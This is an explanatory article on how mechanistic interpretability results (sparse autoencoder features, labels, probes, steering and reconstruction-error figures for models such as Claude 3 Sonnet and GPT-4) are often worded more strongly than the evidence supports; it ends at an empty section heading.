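# Overstated claims of understanding in mechanistic interpretability

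## Interpretability announcements and the tools behind them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Training automatically adjusts billions of these numbers until the network performs well, so the engineers who ran the training can print out every one and still not know why the network answers as it does. Much of the best-known work comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind and several universities and nonprofits also have teams.

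Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) set a demanding standard for "understanding" a network's decision-making in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with authors from many of these groups. Researchers must be able to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues thought the field still had a considerable distance to go. The public, meanwhile, hears about the results in phrases like "mapping the mind" and "tracing the thoughts".

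Some of those phrases are overstated claims. A claim is overstated if its ordinary reading needs stronger evidence than the study behind it provides, whether or not the researcher meant to overstate it. This can happen when a researcher follows the field's usual wording, even if every number in the paper is correct.

### Inside a language model

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, and each of the model's layers in turn reads from it and adds to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper of July 2026, likens the residual stream to a shared memory. At the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. After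 the last layer, multiplying it by a fixed matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores are the model's prediction of the next token. Interpretability researchers mostly want to know what happens between the first layer and the last.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "it" can include information from "the dog" earlier in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons. An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one token, either in the MLP or in the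 residual stream.

Most neurons don't stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. Overlap between these directions causes little interference when few concepts are present at once, and a passage of text usually involves very few of the concepts a model can represent.

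Superposition can't be the only reason a neuron responds to several clues, though. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single on-off neuron and four clues that never occur together, each pointing to a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one clue, the average prediction error (the training loss) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it responds to two clues without telling them apart, the error is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two clues, even though the clues never need to share space.

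### Probes, autoencoders, circuits and interventions

A linear probe is the simplest way to look for a concept in an activation. The researcher collects activations from labelled text, such as polite and rude sentences, and trains a simple classifier or regression to predict the label from the activations. The researcher has to choose the concept in advance.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of active features drawn from a large set. In symbols,

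x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where x is the activation, b is a constant offset, each d is a direction and each f(x) is the strength of that direction in this activation. Training penalises two things: the squared difference between the two sides, and the total of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one of 4,096 closely. Someone then looks at the texts on which a feature is active and gives it a name. The "≈" matters, since an SAE always misses part of the activation.

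A "feature" is a direction in activation space, or a unit of an SAE, proposed to represent one concept. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact, but they thought the recurrence of similar features across models favoured the first view.

A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. Researchers sometimes look for circuits in a large model by studying a replacement model, a copy in which more interpretable parts replace some of the original ones.

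An intervention is a deliberate change to activations to see how the output changes. The experimenter might remove a direction, swap in an activation from another prompt, or add a direction to push behaviour one way, which researchers call steering. Such experiments are easier to run on artificial networks than on brains. As Anthropic pointed out in its October 2023 announcement, a researcher can record every neuron in an artificial network at once, silence or stimulate neurons, and test the network's response to any possible input.

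### The releases, and the four places where a claim appears

On 4 October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer. *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, published the same month, used linear probes. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On 27 March 2025, Anthropic released two papers on circuits, one presenting the method and one applying it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, along with a public summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. On 7 May 2026, it published *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which described a method that trains language models to put activations into words. On 6 July 2026, it released *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced a technique called the J-lens.

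The wording of a claim from a release like these often differs between the body of the paper, its title and abstract, the laboratory's announcement, and the press. In May 2024, Anthropic announced a paper with the dry subtitle *Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet* under the title *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. The announcement describes a "rough conceptual map" of the model's internal states halfway through its computation, and near the end Anthropic concedes that the features were a small subset of the concepts the model had learned. The headline in Axios, *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), omitted these limits. The article's first sentence was more careful than the announcement's title, but less careful than its closing paragraphs. It said the researchers had mapped "portions" of the model's mind, and put the word "mind" in quotation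 marks.

A paper's title can also claim more than its text does. The title of the July 2026 paper states without qualification that certain representations form a global workspace, a term from a theory of consciousness in neuroscience. In the introduction, the researchers write that they do not claim language models reproduce the full architecture that the theory ascribes to the brain. Axios reworded the claim again in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026).

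It is unfair to hold researchers responsible for a headline they didn't write. But a laboratory can't defend its own headline by correcting it in a limitations section that few people will read. Each wording has to be supported by the experiment.

### A scale of evidence

Suppose, as an invented example, that a team announces it has found where a model "detects French". The team could mean any of five things, each harder to establish than the one before:

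1. The property can be read from the activations.
2. Changing the activations changes the output.
3. The model uses the property in this way on ordinary inputs.
4. The account covers the whole mechanism.
5. The account supports a guarantee.

For the first, the team trains a linear probe on activations from the tenth layer, and the probe distinguishes French sentences from English ones 99% of the time. Something in those activations correlates with French, but it might be language identity or it might be accented letters and the word "le". Even if it is language identity, later layers may not use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this possibility to a scoreboard that tracks a game without affecting it.

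The team then adds the probe's direction to the activations while the model is continuing an English story, and the story carries on in French. This shows that the direction can affect the model's output, at least under these conditions. But the added signal may be several times stronger than anything that occurs in normal text. It may also include other things that go with French in the training data, such as a European setting, or cause the switch by a route the model never takes without the intervention. The result therefore doesn't show how the model normally produces French.

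To show that the model uses this direction on ordinary inputs, the team has to start from ordinary French text with nothing added, remove the direction, and check whether the model stops writing French. It also has to remove other directions of the same size, a random one and one that goes with Spanish, and check that the model still writes French. Without those comparisons, the team may only have found something the model needs for fluent text of any kind. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) calls for controls like these, tied to the identity of the property under test, and summarizes the problem as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". ("Attributed" means that some method has assigned a share of the effect to a component.) Showing that a feature is perturbable doesn't establish that the model uses it, though the inference is easy to make. In the May 2024 announcement, for example,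 Anthropic inferred that features were likely "a faithful part of how the model internally represents the world" because manipulating them changed Claude's behaviour.

If removing the direction stops the French in 70% of passages, something else keeps it going in the other 30%, perhaps a second route that relies on word endings. An account of the whole mechanism has to identify that too. It also has to explain how the model computes the French signal from the tokens and how later layers turn the signal into French words, without leaving out anything important.

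A guarantee is even harder to support. If a company promises that its English-only service will never reply in French, a single exception breaks the promise. An explanation of the model that is complete for every passage the team tested could still fail on inputs nobody tried, such as Haitian Creole, French comments in computer code, or prompts written to provoke a French reply. It could also stop being accurate after the next round of training.

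A modest claim can be enough. To sort incoming mail by language, a team may only need a probe tested on that kind of mail. But the team overstates its result if it calls the probe "the model's French detector".

### Why each step needs new evidence

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for keeping such claims apart. It uses a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, or whether A goes along with B. The second is intervention, or whether changing A changes B. The top rung is the counterfactual, or whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the rung above.

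Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may report that effect for the conditions tested, but may not call the result "the refusal mechanism" or expect the effect to hold against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

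Each kind of evidence is compatible with more than one explanation. A correlation between activations and refusal is equally consistent with those activations causing refusal and with an earlier layer encoding some other concept that affects both. Intervening can distinguish these cases, but it can't show that the altered components are necessary, because other pathways might have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them or weighing them, however often, won't reveal the difference, but bringing a magnet near them will.

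Joshi and colleagues' ladder directly covers the lower part of the five-step scale. Reading French from activations is association, and producing French by steering is intervention. The claim that a model uses the direction on ordinary text depends on a counterfactual, namely that a given passage would have come out differently without the direction. Completeness also requires ruling out other mechanisms, which they treat as separate from climbing the ladder. A guarantee further depends on whether a causal finding transfers to new conditions.

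Their view that counterfactual claims about models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision is harder to accept as it stands. With a network, unlike with a patient in a drug trial, a researcher can run the same prompt twice, once with a component and once without it, and compare the results. They answer that this comparison means little until the researcher specifies what stays fixed, for instance whether later layers may compensate for the missing component. That is a real difficulty, but it seems to call for stating the experiment carefully more than for giving up on the question.

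Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often a paper's wording suggests more than its method supports. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they compared the rung each method can reach with the rung the wording suggests. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method supports, 41.1% by one rung and 12.4% by two. The rate was nearly the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere in the papers (52.9%), even though abstracts leave little room for caveats.

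The exact figure deserves little weight. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main annotations, and people checked them for only 12 of the 50 papers. When seven models classified the same claims, their agreement on the strength of the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the target of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. Running Opus 4.5 again with a fixed prompt gave a rate of 41.9%. A hedge such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's rung. The figure also depends on how ordinary words are interpreted. The study's codebook places "encodes" on the top rung, but the researchers' checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association.

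They ask readers not to cite the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. For example, a widely cited paper in the sample described "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm that a network had learned. Its method alone could not establish that much, but several independent groups have since replicated its findings.

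## "We found the feature for": what a feature label supports

The features of a trained SAE have numbers but no names. One well-known feature is number 31,164,353 in a dictionary of about 34 million. Researchers at Anthropic called it "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" because they looked at the texts that activated it most and saw the bridge in essentially all of them. Claims to have found "the feature for" sadness, or for errors in code, start from the same kind of judgement. How far the name can be trusted depends on what the researchers checked after choosing it.

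### How a feature gets its name

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. To label a feature, the researchers looked at the passages that activated it most strongly and named the pattern they saw.

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. It reads some of the examples that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. A language model given only that description then predicts where the feature will be active in new text, and the label's score depends on how well those predictions match the real activations. There are no known correct labels to check against. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated labelling fails, lists this among the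 main obstacles and adds that researchers typically inspect only around a hundred features by hand.

The last step is steering. Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times the highest value they had recorded for it, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of the model steered with this feature, called Golden Gate Claude.

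### Three claims in one phrase

"The feature for bridges" could mean that the feature is active only on bridges, that it is active on every bridge, or that the model uses it when it deals with bridges. These are separate claims, and a list of the examples that activate the feature most strongly doesn't establish any of them.

The "only" claim is about precision, the share of a feature's activations that fit the label. The "every" claim is about recall, the share of cases fitting the label that activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues call these specificity and sensitivity.

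In a hypothetical example, a feature is active on 1,000 tokens in a collection of text. Only 150 of those tokens concern bridges, and bridges occur 300 times in the collection. But the 50 strongest activations all concern bridges, so anyone who reads only those 50 will label the feature "bridges".

precision = 150 / 1,000 = 15%

recall = 150 / 300 = 50%

The feature's 50 strongest activations all fit the label, but most of its activations are on something other than bridges, and it misses half of the 300 bridges. Counting only those 50 activations raises precision to 100% but lowers recall to 50 / 300, or about 17%.

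Neither number bears on whether the model uses the feature.

### What the strongest examples hide

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic measured precision for four features, including the Golden Gate Bridge one. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 activations per feature from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies it). The strong activations all fitted the labels well, but the weak ones fitted less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.

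Templeton and colleagues gave several possible reasons. The strength of an activation might represent the model's confidence, the SAE might separate features imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong. They weren't very concerned, since the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Burget (2024) read the same plots less charitably and called the features "leaky". Burget thought a label was trustworthy only above roughly 0.3 to 0.4 on the plots' activation scale, a level that only a small fraction of activations reach. If that is right, a name based on the strongest examples gives false confidence, because the feature is rarely that active. Joseph Bloom, another interpretability researcher, replied that the underlying information in the model might itself be messy, in which case the SAE isn't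 at fault. That may well be so, but the label would still describe the weak activations poorly.

The four features were also easy cases, since Templeton and colleagues said they chose them for their straightforward interpretations. For a fairer sample, they compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. This is a real result, but neurons are a weak baseline, and an average over random features gives a rarely active feature as much weight as one that is always active. Zhang and Wang (2026) took account of this weighting problem when they examined hundreds of SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features made up a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features with the largest share of the activation, which researchers most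 need to interpret correctly, were systematically less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another.

The problem of misleading top examples predates SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each dataset alone would have suggested a confident label, but the three labels are unrelated.

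Bolukbasi and colleagues then did the same with directions chosen at random. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 82% of the random directions, about the same as for real neurons (80%). They both found one in only 14% of sets of ten sentences drawn at random. Being able to name a pattern in a feature's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the feature means anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also covers only a small part of possible English, so different datasets have different clusters at the far end. They advised researchers to test every label on several datasets.

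### Features that stay silent

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found recall harder to measure, because someone has to produce text about a concept without biasing the result. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in various languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every example. That is impressive for an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations, but the check covered one feature and used very central examples of its concept.

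Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested recall in bulk by having a language model write new texts resembling a feature's activating examples and counting how many activated the feature. In an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, most features did well. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth.

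A failure rate of about 6% is fairly reassuring, but at this size Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the features they sampled, because those features were too rare or did not respond reliably even to shortened versions of their own examples. The remaining features may be simpler than average. They also found that average recall fell as SAEs grew wider, which is a problem because widening the SAE is the obvious remedy when a concept has no feature.

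An automatic score can miss conditions that a label leaves out. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the dataset follows "Hello", the label will probably omit the condition and still get a perfect score. In an informal check of a subset of features, the researchers found that roughly half had essentially perfect descriptions, while the rest had descriptions that were too broad to varying degrees.

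A change of language is a less contrived test of a label. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) selected features from Gemma 3 27B that had labels describing a topic or meaning and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Karne then tested them on the same sentences in Serbian. The features missed the Serbian versions up to four times as often as they missed an English rewording. They also missed Serbian written in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as the same text in Latin script, though only the letters differ. The fourfold figure is an upper bound, since Karne selected the features for responding to English and Russian. Still, an auditor couldn't tell from a label like "violent content" that the feature is less reliable in Serbian.

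Some gaps follow from the way SAEs learn. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seems to detect words starting with S but is not active on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" is active instead, and its direction includes a component of "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" feature to zero, the model became much less likely to give S as the first letter. When they first removed the S component from the "short" feature, setting that feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore had the information about the first letter, but the SAE represented it through a different feature, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption.

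Training favours this because it penalises the total strength of the SAE's active features. Let s be a direction of length 1 for "starts with S", and let t be a direction of length 1, at right angles to s, for everything else about the word "short". The activation on "short" is then s + t. With a separate feature for each direction, both must be active at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing along s + t can rebuild the same activation at strength √2, or about 1.41. Learning the combined feature and switching off "starts with S" for this word therefore lowers the penalty.

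Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. A simple linear probe also identified first letters better than any of the SAEs. Absorption is especially troublesome for anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm, because the cases the feature misses look arbitrary and, by definition, never appear among its top examples.

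Splitting is a milder problem, in which a concept with one feature in a small SAE may have several in a larger one. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. Whether there is a single "feature for San Francisco" therefore depends partly on the size of the SAE the researcher chose to train. Nothing need be lost if the researcher knows about all eleven features, and the finer ones may even be more useful. But they don't always make sense individually. *DECODE* uses the term "incoherent splitting" for two features that divide a concept with no clear boundary between them.

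Other concepts have no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Rarer concepts were more likely to lack a feature. They estimated that an SAE would need around a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. About 65% of the features in their largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The model may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together pick out New York City.

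### Whether the model uses the feature

The best defence of Anthropic's labels is that the researchers tested them beyond the top examples. They chose each label from texts in which the feature was active, then used the feature to steer the model on prompts in which it was inactive, and the effect fitted the label. A label that only described a coincidence in 20 passages would have been unlikely to match that effect.

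The evidence for a code error feature is more persuasive than the evidence for the bridge feature. Templeton and colleagues first saw it respond to a misspelled variable name in Python. It responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages but not to a misspelling in English prose, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs, so it wasn't limited to typos in code. When they raised the feature to three times its maximum on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that wasn't there. When they set it to minus five times its maximum on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have had without the bug. They did not claim that the feature covered every kind of error, and suspected that there were many other error features.

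Steering is causal evidence, but Templeton and colleagues overstate its strength when they call it "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how the model uses the features. As with the invented French detector, boosting a signal far above its normal strength doesn't show what the model does without that boost.

They also ran an experiment better suited to the question. They gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", then removed each active feature in turn and measured how much the prediction "sad" depended on it. Removing a feature for wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness had the two largest effects. Both features were already active without intervention, so the result supports the claim that the model uses them, at least on this prompt.

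Experiments of this kind also show that how strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to its importance. Burget points out that in the paper, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect. A researcher who lists the most active features on a prompt and reads off their labels may be describing features that had little effect on the answer.

### The January 2026 stress test

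Outsiders can't examine Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, so *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tries to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The paper uses a public set of SAEs called Llama Scope, which has about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the feature labels.

The basic results held up. A coffee feature in layer 18 responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose from each of Anthropic's four specificity scores to the next, in sentences written to match them. Steering with it changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Features for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also behaved as their labels suggested.

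Other labels were wrong. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", and so to "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead. The steering result is consistent with the activations, so the feature seems coherent but mislabelled. That explanation is less plausible for a feature labelled as mentions of climate change, which was active on more than 96% of tokens.

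Labels also did little to help choose between similar features. Layer 18 had five features about coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to fit each label, such as "Cold brew" and "Pinot Noir" for the one about wine and coffee, but the labels didn't predict which feature would respond most to which terms.

Steering proved fragile even when a feature could produce the expected topic. Steering with a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1 changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at 2. With a feature for coffee's effects on health, the output mentioned coffee at 5 but a cup of hot tea at 6, and by 8 the grammar was starting to fail. A feature labelled with pigeons made the model give the American robin as its example of a bird. Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, while steering in late layers had little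 effect.

These are all selected examples, and Ronge and colleagues did not estimate how often labels or steering fail. They also used a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries about a thousandth the size of Anthropic's largest, so the features in Claude 3 Sonnet could be better. They argue that even a few easily found failures are concerning if the method is meant for safety-critical uses. This is a fair objection to relying on labels, but it doesn't undermine the claim that SAEs produce some interpretable features, which their own replication supports.

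### The strong feature hypothesis

Some of the hope placed in feature labels depends on the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that everything a network computes consists of operations on directions, each of which stands for something a person could understand on its own. There is plenty of evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent some concepts as directions. If the strong hypothesis is true, a long enough list of labelled features would completely describe the network, and a bigger SAE would be enough to find the missing London boroughs.

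One reason to doubt this is that concepts don't come in a fixed list. A network might represent playing cards with 4 directions for the suits and 13 for the ranks. A large enough SAE could learn 52 features instead, one for each card. Every label would be accurate and the catalogue would look richer, but it would hide the network's simpler scheme of 17 directions.

Some parts of a computation may also have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input. If a language model has internal variables like that, reading the texts that activate them won't reveal what they are for.

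A system can also act on knowledge that it doesn't store in any one place. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it searched through thousands of continuations. The program records its choice, but it need not have a component that represents the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. If a language model's goals or habits were tacit in this sense, even a perfect catalogue of its features could leave them out.

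SAEs can be useful without the strong hypothesis. A researcher looking for examples of something worrying needs only some of the model's concepts to have features. But even a correct label leaves much unexplained. A feature labeled "Arabic" might respond only to letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also respond to grammar, and the label would be correct either way.

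## How much of a model's activity is explained

Even if every label in an SAE's dictionary were correct, the labels would describe only the part of each activation that the SAE reconstructs. The rest is the reconstruction error. Researchers mainly measure it by comparing the reconstructed activations with the real ones, or by running the model with the reconstructed ones and measuring how much worse it predicts text. A figure such as "90% of variance explained" comes from the first method, and "explained" there is a statistical term that doesn't imply anyone understands the features.

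### Two measures of what is missing

Unexplained variance is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total squared variation of the activations around their mean:

unexplained variance = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − m‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, m is the mean activation, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared entries of v. Both averages run over many tokens. The unexplained share ranges from 0% for a perfect SAE to 100% for one that always returns m.

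Suppose an activation is (3, 4) after the mean is subtracted, so its squared length is 3² + 4² = 25. One SAE reconstructs it as (3, 3) and another as (2, 4). Each is off by 1 in one coordinate, so each leaves 1/25, or 4%, unexplained. If the next layer uses only the second coordinate, the first SAE's error changes that layer's input from 4 to 3, while the second SAE's error has no effect on it. The two SAEs still get the same score because the formula doesn't account for what later layers use.

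A researcher can distinguish these two SAEs by measuring how much each one's reconstructions raise the model's loss (its average prediction error). The researcher runs the model on ordinary text, replaces the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, and lets the later layers run as usual.

A raw rise in loss is hard to interpret, so many papers report the share of loss "recovered" relative to a much worse replacement for the model's activations, usually all zeros. In an invented example, the model's normal loss is 2, replacing the residual stream with zeros raises it to 12, and replacing it with the SAE's reconstructions raises it to 2.5. The SAE recovers (12 − 2.5) / (12 − 2) = 95% of the loss, yet the model's loss is 25% higher than normal. Zeros do so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

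### The figures for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton and colleagues reported that each of their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the middle layer's activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the model did.

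Their steering experiments don't test how much the missing part matters. To steer the model, they split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, changed one feature in the reconstruction, and added the error back unchanged. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of one feature. But because everything the SAE missed was still there, a steered model's fluent conversation is not evidence that the SAE has captured what the model needs for conversation.

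In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI ran the replacement test on GPT-4. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. When they substituted the SAE's reconstructions for the real activations, GPT-4's loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. On the "recovered" scale, with zeros as the baseline, the same SAE scores 98.2%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the 98.2% would probably think the activations were almost fully explained. Gao and colleagues put the compute figure in the main text and the 98.2% in a footnote.

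OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, also reported the roughly tenfold drop in effective compute in its discussion of limitations, and acknowledged that the SAE "does not capture all the behavior of the original model." A model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a tenfold cut in compute changes the loss by a much smaller proportion and doesn't mean that 90% of GPT-4's abilities disappeared. On the other hand, the test replaced activations at only one layer and used only 64 tokens of context, which the researchers thought might be too few to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

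Gao and colleagues also asked how the error would fall if they spent more on the SAE. They fitted this curve to a series of SAEs:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The error is the fraction of variance the SAE leaves unexplained, measured after rescaling all activations to the same length. The curve gives an error of about 0.24 at C = 0.00001 and 0.146 at C = 1, where training the SAE takes as much compute as pretraining GPT-4 did. The error on this curve stays above 0.09 however much compute is used.

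That last number is an extrapolation far beyond the SAEs they trained, and nobody has proved that 9% of GPT-4's activity is impossible for SAEs to explain. The floor also depends on how many features may be active at once. Another of their fits, for SAEs trained until they stopped improving, implies a floor of about 0.20 with 32 active features per token and 0.16 with 512. They were not sure at first that there should be a floor, but including one made the curves fit substantially better. One possible reason they gave is that part of each activation is unstructured noise, which no dictionary of features could compress.

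### Why 90% explained is not 90% understood

An SAE can reconstruct activations well using features that nobody understands. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited size could have a direction for every possible activation. It would then explain 100% of the variance with one active feature per token, but researchers would learn nothing from it. The SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained were far from that extreme, but they judged that a large share of the features' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single concept well.

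They tried to measure understanding more directly on GPT-2, a much smaller model. They described each feature by the short patterns of tokens that activate it, then ran the model with the activation strengths those descriptions predicted instead of the real ones. At best, the model beat a baseline that predicts each token from the one before it, but it lost most of what the SAE had reconstructed. Token patterns are crude descriptions, and richer ones would surely do better, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct far more of a model's activity than the descriptions of its features explain.

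The features an SAE finds can also be the wrong ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by adding together a few directions at a time from a known list of 3,200, some used much more often than others. They trained four types of SAE on these activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, a little above the minimum Anthropic reported for Claude 3 Sonnet. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. Real activations surely have more structure than directions drawn at random, so these percentages don't carry over to Claude or GPT-4, but the experiment shows that an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most of the true directions.

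Sometimes the variance figure is high because of a single direction. In many language models, early layers write a few enormous numbers into the residual stream at certain tokens, which attention uses as a kind of resting place. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the direction with the most variance accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the total in the middle layers of ten models. An SAE that gets this one direction right has explained most of the variance before it has represented anything else. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

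total unexplained ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of everything else

One set of sparse autoencoders for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the model's activations, but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The overall figure understated the error outside that direction by a factor of about 890.

This doesn't affect every published SAE. Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the main direction was 1.02 to 1.05 times the total error in several public collections, including the original Gemma Scope, which Google made for its Gemma 2 models. In Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice the total. Rescaling the activations can account for most of the difference. For the same OpenAI dictionary for GPT-2, the ratio was 10.9 on the raw activations and 1.03 on the rescaled ones. So a variance figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers also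 describe how they prepared the activations.

In a personal research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, the two measures gave very different results for one SAE. It explained 96% of the variance in a middle layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, yet replacing the layer's activations with its reconstructions raised the model's loss by about 77%. The SAE had only 8 active features per token and very little training. Later checks in the log showed that longer training greatly reduced the damage for similar SAEs, so the 77% increase reflects that particular SAE more than SAEs in general.

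### The dark matter of sparse autoencoders

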